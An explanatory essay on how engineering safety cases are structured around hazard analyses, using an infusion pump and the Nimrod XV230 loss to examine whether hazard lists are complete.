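# Structuring safety cases around hazard analyses, and making completeness arguments explicit

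## What safety cases and hazard analyses are

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms, military aircraft and medical devices, often because a regulator wants to see one before the system goes into service. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any critical property. For instance, a case that a hospital network is secure against intruders is an assurance case but not a safety case.

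Many safety cases are organized around a list of hazards. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to a loss, and a loss is an outcome that the people affected want to avoid, such as a death. Engineers compile the list through hazard analysis, a systematic study of what the hazards are, what could cause them and what could follow from them. They then argue that the design eliminates or controls each hazard. This is called a hazard-directed argument. The conclusion that the system is safe follows only if the list leaves out nothing important. The part of a safety case meant to establish that nothing important is missing is called a completeness argument, and authors often omit it.

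### The infusion pump

A hospital infusion pump is a simple example. It pushes a drug from a bag or syringe down a line into the patient, at a rate that a nurse sets. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers present their safety information about a new or modified pump as a safety case. The agency had reviewed accident reports and recalls across the industry. The most frequent problems were software error messages, mistakes in use, broken components, failed batteries, failed alarms, and pumps that delivered too much or too little. Some manufacturers had reported the problem as "unknown", and later analysis traced many of those reports to design faults.

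Suppose that a manufacturer lists five hazards for its pump:

1. Overdose: the pump delivers more of the drug than the prescription allows, or delivers it too fast.
2. Underdose: the pump delivers too little, too slowly, or stops.
3. Air in the line: air travels down the line towards the patient's bloodstream.
4. Blocked line: the pump keeps pushing against a blockage, and pressure builds up that a sudden release would discharge into the patient.
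5. Silent alarm: something has gone wrong and the pump alerts nobody.

The list is invented, but its entries are close to the problems that the FDA describes. *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0*, by Arney, Jetley and colleagues, gives real hazards and requirements for a generic pump, as the starting point for formal models of such devices.

### Claims, evidence and argument

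*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides a case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a true-or-false statement that needs support, such as "the pump is acceptably safe for hospital use". Evidence is what engineers have found out about the system from tests, analyses and field records. The argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claim. Older methods of assurance mostly leave the argument unstated. For example, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft set out 71 objectives that developers of the most critical software must meet, but give no explicit account of why meeting them makes the software good enough.

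Nobody can get from test results to "acceptably safe" in one move, so authors work in steps. They replace a broad claim with several narrower claims that are meant to add up to it, which is called decomposition, and repeat this until each remaining claim is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. Rushby writes every step in the same logical form:

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

Here c is the broader claim and each p is a narrower claim or an item of evidence. For the pump, p₁ might be "the design controls overdose", p₂ "the design controls underdose", and so on up to p₅. These five premises do not imply that the pump is safe, since it could still hurt somebody in a sixth way. The step to c needs another premise, p₆, which is "no other hazard matters". A claim that serves to justify the step is called a side-claim.

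In Rushby's own example, an engineer concludes that an aircraft component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The conclusion follows only on the assumption that the aircraft has no other modes of operation. Rushby finds little difference between assumptions like this and the other premises, because the conclusion needs all of them to be true. If he is right, the pump's safety case depends on p₆ as much as on p₁, and a reviewer who wants pages of test data for p₁ has no good reason to accept p₆ on trust.

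Rushby calls a step in an argument deductive if true premises guarantee the claim, and inductive if they strongly suggest it without guaranteeing it. Most safety arguments contain inductive steps, and he reports that the field has no generally accepted way to measure how strong such a step is. Reviewers therefore look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. Rushby compares a defeater to a hazard because it is a way for the argument to go wrong. Authors may also add a separate confidence argument, which explains why readers should trust the safety argument and its evidence.

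Two ways of setting out a safety case are widely used. The more graphical one is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which an author draws the argument as a diagram with six kinds of element. The GSN standard comes from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC).

| GSN element | What it holds | In a case for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The pump is acceptably safe for hospital use |
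| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the narrower goals below it | Argue over each listed hazard in turn |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Report on flow-rate tests |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim or strategy | The list of five hazards |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The list contains every credible hazard |
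| Justification | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | The regulator asks for an argument about hazards |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. "SupportedBy" runs from a goal to whatever is meant to establish it, and "InContextOf" runs to the context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, so no goal can support itself. An argument can follow these rules and still be bad. The SCSC warns that the notation records what an author asserts and does not establish that it is true.

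Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) comes from the British firm Adelard. Its three main elements, claims, arguments and evidence, correspond to goals, strategies and solutions in GSN. Rushby considers the two notations visually similar, apart from the shapes and the direction of the arrows, and sees a larger difference in emphasis. GSN users tend to rely on the diagram to present the argument, while CAE users write more about why each step holds. Adelard supplies standard building blocks for steps, such as decomposition by component or by operating environment, with the side conditions under which each block is valid. A premise like p₆ therefore fits more naturally in CAE, though an author can state it in either notation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also describes claim trees, which amount to a simplified GSN.

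### From narrative reports to structured arguments

Safety cases did not originally require an explicit argument. As Rushby tells the history, the British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation introduced in 1965 made them compulsory. These cases were essentially narratives that described the plant and the reasons for its design. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor type that relied more heavily on computers, including for the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they introduced the "structured safety case", which had to include an argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals.

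Accidents led other industries to adopt the practice. In 1972, a British government committee under Lord Robens recommended that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes on the platforms.

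For some time, safety cases presented their arguments in prose that made them hard to find. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, reported in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied to extract its argument. The argument was often convincing once found. GSN, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and CAE were both attempts to make the argument easier to find. FDA's guidance allows infusion pump manufacturers to satisfy the law without a safety case, although Rushby lists the pumps among the products for which a regulator now requires one.

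### Two meanings of "hazard"

Engineers disagree about what belongs on a hazard list because they define "hazard" differently. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in July 2025, so this definition is current. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. By this definition, a chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind blows the gas out to sea.

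The first definition covers anything that could hurt someone, so the pump's hazards include the drug itself, the mains voltage and the battery. An engineer looks for such hazards by listing materials, energy sources and moving parts. Under the second definition, none of these is a hazard. Leveson and Thomas exclude any state that the system must be in to do its job, such as the drug flowing into a vein. They would treat a dead battery as a cause of a hazard, underdose. They want causes kept off the list at this stage because an analyst who starts by naming component failures will more easily overlook less obvious causes. They would probably object to the pump manufacturer's fifth entry, since an alarm is a component, and might include the blocked line under overdose and underdose.

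What counts as a complete list of hazards depends on the definition. A list of sources has to cover every object and form of energy that could do harm, and it has no natural end. A list of system states can be short, and Leveson and Thomas advise no more than about seven to ten entries, partly because gaps are harder to see in a long list. But a short list covers only the top level, so most of what could go wrong has to be found in the search for causes. A reviewer can therefore learn very little from the number of entries, since a list of five system states may cover more or less than a list of two hundred sources of harm.

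The two definitions also differ in what they cover. Leveson and Thomas count anything stakeholders find unacceptable as a loss, including a leak of sensitive information. A leak of patient records through the pump's wireless link is a loss by their definition, but it counts as harm under ISO/IEC's definition only if it damages health, property or the environment.

### How four hazard analyses work

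A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from what the designers intended. The method grew out of work at the British chemical company ICI, where in 1963 a team of three spent four months going through the design of a new phenol plant. A team divides the design into sections, writes down what each section is supposed to do, and then applies a fixed set of guidewords: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than. For example, the pump's line is supposed to carry a particular drug at 5 millilitres an hour. "No" flow suggests a blockage and "more" flow an overdose. "As well as" might lead someone to think of air travelling along with the drug, and "other than" of a different drug. For each deviation that makes sense, the team looks for causes and consequences and decides whether the existing safeguards are enough. The work is slow. A medium-sized chemical plant with around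 1,200 pieces of equipment takes about 40 meetings. Two teams can also get different results from the same design, because the guidewords only prompt people's imagination.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from a system's components. An analyst lists the components, identifies how each can fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. The pump's motor, for example, can stop and cause an underdose, or run too fast and cause an overdose. Its pressure sensor can stick at a normal reading, so that the pump fails to detect a blockage. The parts list gives the analyst a definite stopping point, which helps when somebody asks whether the analysis is finished. The method tends to miss harm that occurs without a component failure. If a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0, the patient can receive an overdose even though every component of the pump meets its specification.

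A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst puts one hazard, such as an overdose, at the top, identifies what would be sufficient to cause it, and then does the same for each cause. OR gates join causes that are each sufficient alone, and AND gates join causes that must occur together. Suppose an overdose requires the controller to command too much flow and a separate cut-off to fail. If each happens in one infusion in 1,000, and neither makes the other more likely, they coincide in one infusion in a million (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶). If both depend on the same faulty clock, the multiplication is wrong and the true figure could be far higher. A fault tree can be very good at exposing the causes of a known hazard, but it doesn't help analysts find hazards they haven't thought of.

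System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Leveson and Thomas describe it in four steps. In the first, analysts agree on the losses to prevent and derive the system-level hazards from them. In the second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between people and components. For the pump, a nurse sets the rate, the pump's controller drives the motor, sensors report pressure and flow to the controller, and the display and alarms report to the nurse.

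In the third step, the analysts take each command in the diagram and identify when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four possibilities: a controller fails to give a needed command; it gives one that causes a hazard; it gives one too early, too late or in the wrong order; or the command stops too soon or lasts too long. An example of the last type is "The controller keeps the motor running after the prescribed volume has gone in", which the analysts would link to overdose. They record such an action even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not work. In the fourth step, they write loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action could happen. For example, a sensor may have drifted, the software may contain a design error, or the nurse may have misread a confusing screen.

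Leveson and Thomas call their four categories of unsafe control "provably complete". The claim covers only the ways a given command can be unsafe, and does not guarantee that the analysts identified every command or every loss. However, Leveson and Thomas treat the early lists as provisional and expect later steps to reveal hazards that the analysts missed.

### Internal and external completeness

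A safety case can be complete in two senses. It has internal completeness if every hazard on its list has claims and evidence that address it, and external completeness if the list covers the hazards that exist in the world.

Suppose the pump's manufacturer has strong evidence against all five hazards. Its safety case is then internally complete, and a careful reader can confirm this by checking each branch. But if a nurse hangs a bag of the wrong drug, the pump will deliver it at exactly the set rate, with no air in the line, no blockage and nothing for the alarm to detect. None of the five entries covers this, and cross-checking within the document would not reveal the gap. Fault trees for the five hazards would not have found it either, but a HAZOP team might have, using the guide word "other than".

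Improving one property can worsen the other. If the manufacturer adds "wrong drug" to the list, external completeness improves, but the case is internally incomplete until somebody supplies the argument and evidence for the new entry. Quietly dropping a hazard that is hard to argue improves internal completeness but makes the list less externally complete.

An example in the SCSC's GSN standard involves both internal and external completeness. Its strategy is to argue "by appeal to elimination of all hazards". The context element, "All identified system hazards", is the list that an internal check would use. The assumption attached to the strategy, "All credible hazards have been identified", is a claim of external completeness. Authors deliberately leave GSN assumptions unsupported, so they can follow the rules of the notation perfectly without giving any reason to believe this one. The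 SCSC presents the example to illustrate the symbols, not as a model of good practice, but it accurately shows that this assumption is the weak point.

How much external completeness has to cover depends partly on what "safe" means. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and accept that every product carries some residual risk, which is the risk left after all protective measures are in place. In the same guide, they describe a safe product as one that protects people from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause harm. These two statements are not quite consistent, because an unrecognized hazard can carry an intolerable risk. The guide's procedure for reducing risk is more demanding than "recognized" suggests. Under it, readers should identify each hazard from installation through maintenance and repair to disposal, including reasonably foreseeable hazardous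 situations, and consider predictable misuse as well as intended use.

The boundary of the system matters just as much. Under FDA's guidance, an infusion pump system includes the user, the patient, the surroundings and any connected network, along with the pump and the line. A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to argue that the wrong bag is the nurse's error and outside the pump's safety case.

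## The case for organising the argument by hazards

Much of the case for hazard-directed arguments comes from the University of York, where Tim Kelly and his colleagues developed them from the 1990s onwards. They reason that regulators ask for a safety case because the system might hurt somebody, and that it would do so through a hazard, so the argument should deal with each hazard in turn. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues call this best practice in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. They also want every claim in the main argument to describe the system or one of its parts, and to bear on how a hazard could arise. Claims about the skill of the staff or the quality of the tests go into a separate confidence argument.

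The York engineers think a safety argument can usefully cover more than hazards. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) sketches a three-branch argument for a new car braking system. One branch covers hazards, and the other two are that the brakes comply with the law, standards and best practice, and that they improve on existing brakes. Only the hazard branch deals directly with how the car could hurt somebody.

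### Kelly's pattern

Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns*, noticed that engineers often wrote new safety cases by copying passages from old ones. The copied argument could rest on assumptions that held only for the old system, and copying also spread any flaws. They proposed recording good arguments as patterns, an idea that software designers had taken from the architect Christopher Alexander. A safety case pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system, plus notes on when to use it and what can go wrong. The Safety Critical Systems Club still offers a catalogue of these patterns, though it warns that some need updating to match the current GSN standard.

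Kelly and McDermid describe hazard-directed breakdown as one of the fundamental patterns, a way to divide and conquer. An author builds the argument in four steps:

1. State the top claim, and attach context that fixes its terms: which system, what use, and what counts as acceptably safe.
2. Choose the strategy "argue over each identified hazard", and attach the hazard list as context.
3. Write one claim for each hazard on the list, stating that its risk is acceptable.
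4. Decompose each of these claims until it rests on evidence.

The example is a control system with three hazards. The designers have eliminated the first. The second has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any year, and the third less than one in a thousand. Formal verification (mathematical proof about the software) supports the claim that the first hazard was eliminated, and fault trees support the two probabilities. A justification element explains that the stricter figure is the limit for catastrophic hazards.

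Limits like this apply to one hazard at a time. If a system had 50 catastrophic hazards, each just inside the limit, the chance of at least one occurring in a given year could be as high as 50 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 20,000. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that arguing that the overall risk is acceptable takes more than arguing that the risk from each hazard is acceptable. So the top claim may not follow from the branches, even if the list of hazards is complete.

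*Safety Case Patterns*, a NASA report by Denney and Pai (2015), extends Kelly's pattern below the level of hazards. Engineers often keep hazards in a table, with columns for causes, mitigations and the safety requirements that follow. Denney and Pai turn the table into claims that the design mitigates each hazard, manages each cause and meets each requirement. They also wrote an algorithm that fills in patterns from tables automatically. This makes it easy to keep the argument consistent with the table, but does not help establish external completeness.

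### The argument for the infusion pump

For the hospital pump, the top claim is "the pump is acceptably safe for hospital use". The context would include the design document, the user manual and a definition of "acceptably safe". A common definition in Britain is that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it any further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The strategy is to argue over each of the five hazards in the manufacturer's list, which produces five branches. The controls and evidence below are invented, but a real manufacturer might offer something similar.

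| Branch | Controls | Evidence at the leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | Dose limits for each drug; a cut-off that stops the motor if it runs too fast | Trials with nurses; flow-rate tests; fault tree |
| Underdose | Flow sensor; backup battery | Flow-rate tests at low rates; battery endurance tests |
| Air in the line | Detector that stops the motor | Tests with bubbles of known size |
| Blocked line | Pressure limit | Tests that measure the pressure and the volume released |
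| Silent alarm | Self-test at switch-on; second buzzer with its own power supply | FMEA of the alarm circuit; tests with deliberate faults |

Most branches need more than one level. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump, where too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. They divide the risk of excess insulin by delivery mode: the steady background flow, the extra dose that a patient takes at meals or to correct a high reading, and the priming of the pump before use. They then divide the extra dose into infusions that the patient commanded and infusions that the patient did not. These two claims cover every case as long as "commanded" has a clear meaning. They point out that it may not, since some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth and an attacker could send one. Logic does not guarantee that the list of three delivery modes is complete,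 so somebody has to check it against the design.

The hospital pump's overdose branch can use the same division. Either the pump delivers more than the nurse set, or the nurse set it to deliver too much. Flow-rate tests and the fault tree are evidence about whether the motor could run too fast, and trials with nurses are evidence about whether a nurse could type 50 instead of 5.0.

### Reasons for using hazards

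After reviewing a number of safety cases and talking to the people who approve them, Kelly found that authors often supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees or FMEA tables but hardly explained what these were meant to establish. In a hazard-directed argument, every document supports a claim about a particular hazard. The bubble tests in the pump's safety case, for example, are meant to show that the air detector works, so a reviewer can ask whether the bubbles were small enough to show this. If an author can't link a document to a claim about a hazard, it probably doesn't belong in the main argument.

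A reviewer can also start from a danger and trace it to its control. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly argue over each hazard for the sake of this traceability. Traceability matters especially for software, which can hurt people only through the system it runs in. A claim that the pump's software meets its specification gives a doctor little idea of what would happen to a patient if the claim were false. In Hawkins and Kelly's pattern, the safety case author takes each system hazard the software could contribute to, lists the ways it could contribute, and argues that the design manages each one. A rounding error in the pump's rate calculation would therefore appear under both overdose and underdose.

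The structure also fits a record engineers already keep: the hazard log, a running list of a system's hazards and what the project has done about them. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, found it was usually the only place where anyone recorded how early safety analysis had led to particular requirements and design decisions. If the argument has one branch per log entry, an author who sees a change in the log knows which part of the argument to revisit. But Wilson and colleagues thought the log was more useful for structuring a finished safety case than for building one, which is partly why they developed GSN.

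An argument organised by hazards can be started before the design is settled, because a preliminary hazard analysis needs only an outline of the system. Kelly retells what happened when the nuclear company BNFL designed a plant at Sellafield. The designers completed a firm proposal before the safety department saw it, and the department found hazards so serious that nobody could write a convincing safety case. The company paid for a redesign, again left the safety case until afterwards, and ran into further problems. It got an acceptable design only on the third redesign, when it made the safety case part of the design requirements. This is good evidence for thinking about safety early, but weaker evidence for organising the argument by hazards, since an argument with another structure might have exposed the same problems if it had been started in time.

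Kelly and McDermid's ALARP pattern, which dates from 1997, is meant to match the effort to the risk. The author sorts the identified hazards into three classes and argues differently for each:

- If a risk is intolerable, the designers must eliminate the hazard or reduce its risk until it belongs in a lower class.
- If a risk is tolerable, the author must argue that the system can't provide its benefits without the hazard, that the designers have taken measures to reduce the risk, and that further reduction would be disproportionately expensive.
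- If a risk is negligible, the author only has to show that it is negligible.

An overdose would need a full argument, while a finger pinched in the pump's door might need only a paragraph. The saving in effort depends on estimating the risks correctly, and a hazard that nobody listed gets no effort. Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011), in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, write that software safety cases encourage developers to do only work that reduces risk, but concede that developers don't always manage this.

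The remaining reason is psychological. An author who sets out to show that the pump is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is, and having to deal with overdoses plausibly counters this by making the author think about how overdoses happen. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because the author can still be too easily satisfied with the answer to each hazard or with the list of hazards.

### Hawkins's method

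Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that many safety cases are poor. Drawing on the official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod and on criticism by Nancy Leveson, he identifies three problems. The first is confirmation bias, in which authors look for evidence that supports their initial conclusion and ignore evidence against it. The second is that authors often write the safety case after development is over, when it can no longer change the design. The third is that some organizations treat the safety case as a required document to be produced and then shelved. Other engineers have responded with new notations and software tools, but Hawkins thinks the existing notations are good enough and the process needs to improve.

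His method has six stages:

1. Develop one level of the argument that the risks are acceptable.
2. Look for challenges, meaning reasons why that level might be wrong.
3. Choose how to respond to each challenge.
4. Carry out the responses, then return to the first stage for the next level.
5. Give the safety case to reviewers who did not help to write it.
6. Monitor the system in use, and update the safety case when something changes.

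The main novelty is in the second stage. Developers usually leave it to a reviewer at the end to look for weaknesses, whereas Hawkins wants them to look for weaknesses in their own argument every time they extend it. He asks them to concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the safety case, and accepts that some levels will have none. He also asks them to record the challenges they have answered, so that later readers can see what they considered.

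Hawkins works through the method with an insulin pump whose hazard log has three entries: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers write a top claim, attach the log as context, and draw a branch for each entry. Then they look for weaknesses in the argument. The manufactured pump might differ from the design document. Users might modify the pump, or hospitals might use it in ways that the manual does not cover. The hazard log might also be incomplete. It omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard reported with earlier pumps.

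He allows the developers five kinds of response to a challenge: they can rebut it, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor for contrary evidence. In the example, they rebut the challenge about modifications with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. They plan training and audits to deal with misuse. They add allergic reaction to the log and draw a fourth branch for it.

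There are two responses to the general worry that the hazard log is incomplete. The first is a confidence argument that the developers identified hazards through a rigorous and clearly defined process, that experienced people followed it correctly, and that others reviewed the log thoroughly. The second is a scheme for users to report new hazards once the pump is in service.

This is a real improvement on taking the list for granted, because the developers have to write down that it may be incomplete and then answer the challenge. But a rigorous process can still miss a hazard, and a reporting scheme may reveal one only after it has hurt a patient. For example, in the earlier paper, Hawkins and colleagues listed five hazards for their own insulin pump, including electric shock. Hawkins's 2025 log does not include electric shock, even after the developers have added allergic reaction. Both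 are simplified teaching examples, so the omission is hardly a lapse, but a reader who had only the newer diagram would see no sign of it.

Hawkins illustrates the method only with this pump. He leaves larger examples, and trials by independent developers, to future work, so it is not yet known whether the method produces better safety cases.

### Joining fault trees, FMEA and STPA in one argument

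Even when every hazard has its own branch, the argument within a branch can still make large jumps. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, complain that safety arguments tend to stay too abstract. An author may cite an entire fault tree analysis as a single item of evidence. The reader then learns that somebody did the analysis, but not what they found or what the designers changed as a result. Other authors pack complicated reasoning into one strategy, or give context that nobody can trace to its source. Gleirscher and Carlan think these habits reduce the confidence an argument deserves and make it harder to reuse.

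The proposed solution is a pattern in which the argument follows the steps of the hazard analysis. The top of its three modules divides the hazards into system-level dangerous events and dangerous failures of single components. Analysts study the events with fault trees or STPA, and the component failures with FMEA.

The middle module contains the causal reasoning, and its form depends on the method:

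- For a fault tree, the author argues over each critical combination of faults that could bring about the event, and claims that the designers have eliminated it or made it rare enough.
- For FMEA, the author argues over each failure mode with a high risk score, and claims both that the analysts identified it correctly and that the designers mitigated it.
- For STPA, the author starts from an accident and argues over the hazards and unsafe commands that could lead to it.

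In the bottom module, the author claims that the engineers responded to each cause by identifying a requirement, changing the design to implement it and verifying the change. The author cites evidence for each step.

Gleirscher and Carlan apply the pattern to train doors. One dangerous event is the train departing with its doors open. The fault tree shows that this could happen if an optical encoder and additional infrared sensors are all faulty, and the designers respond with more robust sensors. The FMEA starts from a component fault, in which the controller calculates the wrong door position. The designers respond with the same robust sensors, a fault detector in the controller, and a wiring check during assembly. A reader can see that two analyses with different starting points led to the same design change, which would be hard to notice if each analysis were a single symbol at the bottom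 of the diagram. The example uses only fault trees and FMEA, so it doesn't show how the STPA part works.

Gleirscher and Carlan also tried an early version of the pattern with 18 master's students, who worked in groups of three on train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Four of the six groups could use the pattern directly to build an argument from their analyses. This suggests that trained beginners can learn the pattern, but not that it improves their arguments, because the study reports no comparison with arguments that students wrote without it.

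The pattern makes the path from a known hazard to its control much more explicit, but does little about unknown hazards. Gleirscher and Carlan use "relative completeness" to mean that the pattern fits most safety cases that rely on the three methods, not that those safety cases cover most hazards. For simplicity, they leave out common-cause failures, such as the faulty clock that could disable two of the pump's protections at once. They also assume that the analysts have done the hazard analysis properly, and say that how to argue for this is an important question for future work.

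### Where the completeness premise sits

In Hawkins's insulin pump example, "adequately safe" means that the risk associated with *all* hazards is as low as reasonably practicable, but the argument covers the *identified credible* hazards. The completeness premise, p₆, has to justify the step from the identified credible hazards to all hazards. An author could remove the need for that step by defining safety as the control of identified hazards, but the hospital pump's five branches would then establish the top claim even though a nurse could still hang a bag of the wrong drug.

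The word "identified" in the strategy therefore limits what the branches cover but gives no reason to think they cover enough. Proponents of the pattern have dealt with the premise in several ways.

| Version | Where the hazard list sits | How the premise appears | Support for the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and McDermid, ALARP pattern | Context | It doesn't appear | None |
| Hawkins and colleagues, introductory diagram | Context | As an assumption | None |
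| Hawkins and colleagues, insulin pump | Context | As a claim in the confidence argument | Required, but not worked out |
| Hawkins and Kelly, software pattern | Context | As an assumption | An argument elsewhere, for the whole system |
| Hawkins, insulin pump | Context | As a challenge, then as a claim in the confidence argument | Claims about the identification process, plus reports from users |

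Every version includes the hazard list as context, but this is not an argument that the list is complete. Kelly and McDermid do tell authors to make sure that their three classes of risk cover every identified hazard, but this checks only internal completeness.

Hawkins and Kelly allow a software safety argument to rest on the assumption that "all system hazards have been correctly identified", because only people who study the whole system can identify its hazards. However, somebody must demonstrate the assumption at the system level. One level down, they require a claim instead of an assumption. The claim is that the engineers have completely and correctly identified the ways in which the software could contribute to each hazard, and it needs its own supporting argument. Hawkins and Kelly call this claim crucial because it justifies arguing over the list of contributions. They also warn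 that replacing a similar claim further down with an assumption would significantly reduce the assurance that the argument provides. The same reasoning seems to apply to the hazard list at the top.

Hawkins and colleagues come close to drawing that conclusion. They begin with a diagram that includes the assumption that all hazards have been identified, and then require a confidence argument for the hazard list, because omitting a hazard might invalidate the safety claim. They consider the strategy of arguing over hazards simple to justify because safety engineers widely accept it. But the confidence argument they develop in detail is about whether the design document describes the pump accurately, and they do not write the one for the hazard list.

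## The case against organising the argument by hazards

There are five objections to organising a safety case by hazards. The first is that the case gives no argument that the hazard list is complete. The others are that separate branches hide combined risks, that a list of hazards does not explain why a design works, that nobody can list all the hazards of a system with open-ended uses, and that hazard logs turn into paperwork. Nancy Leveson of MIT, co-author of the STPA handbook, has a more basic objection to the practice of arguing that a system is safe.

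### The missing premise

A hazard-directed argument depends on the premise that no hazard outside its list matters, and critics object that its structure makes this premise easy to overlook. A reader who finds good evidence under each of the pump's five branches will tend to think the work is done, and nothing in the diagram prompts them to consider an omitted hazard, such as the wrong bag of drug.

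The English judge Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) repeats Tim Kelly's warning about diagrams that claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log for the rest. Kelly worried that the real mitigation is often less straightforward. The claim also gives no reason to think that the engineers identified enough hazards.

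One reply is that a safety case should claim less. Kelly and John McDermid advised arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", since no system is absolutely safe and users normally receive one with limitations. Haddon-Cave agreed, and recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". This is more honest, but the argument still depends on having identified all the serious risks. Whatever the document is called, a regulator deciding whether patients should be connected to a pump needs to know about all of them.

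A better reply is to show the doubt in the diagram. GSN now lets a safety case author draw challenges to a claim. Hawkins gives an example in which a keyword-guided brainstorm and a register of threats support the claim that the developers have identified all threats. One challenge is that the register omits a threat, and the answer is that this threat is unrealistic where the system operates. Another is that structured brainstorming is a poor method, and the answer cites standards that recommend it. The diagram then shows both challenges as defeated. A reader can at least see the premise and judge the answers. The second answer looks weak, because a standard's recommendation is little evidence of how many threats a brainstorm misses.

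The logical part of the objection holds, because no amount of evidence about the listed hazards can show that the list is complete. The charge of concealment applies only to authors who leave out the premise that the list is complete, although some published patterns have made it easy to omit. Arguments divided in other ways have the same problem, since their authors also have to show that the parts together support the overall claim.

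### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod safety case is the best-known example of one that failed, and its details pose problems for both supporters and critics of organising the argument by hazards. They are more complicated than the common description of a safety case that overlooked a danger.

XV230 was a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006 it had just refuelled in the air over southern Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes what followed. The crew received two warnings almost at once, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist in another bay. The aircraft lost pressure within a minute, and the pilots turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died. The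 crew could not have reached the fire, and there was no automatic system to put it out.

The wreckage soon disappeared, so investigators could establish only the probable cause. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), whose executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel ignited on a hot duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The manufacturers created the danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot air system to a cooling pack in about 1979, and adding permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. The most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refuelling.

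The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, prepared between 2001 and 2005. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts its cost at £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the ministry's project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

The list of hazards included the fatal one, H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot duct. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified". H73 was both open and unclassified. Many of the unfinished entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. The Review found that BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading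 any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

At the inquest, Army Technology reported, the team's leader said the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable". He thought it should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Review says this should have been a "wake up call".

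The Review's summary says that the safety case "missed the key dangers", which is true only in the sense that nobody dealt with them. H73 had an entry but no adequate argument or evidence, so this was mainly a failure of internal completeness. The refuelling equipment is a less clear case, because the Review treats it as a second source of fire risk that careful work would have identified, which suggests that the search for causes was also incomplete.

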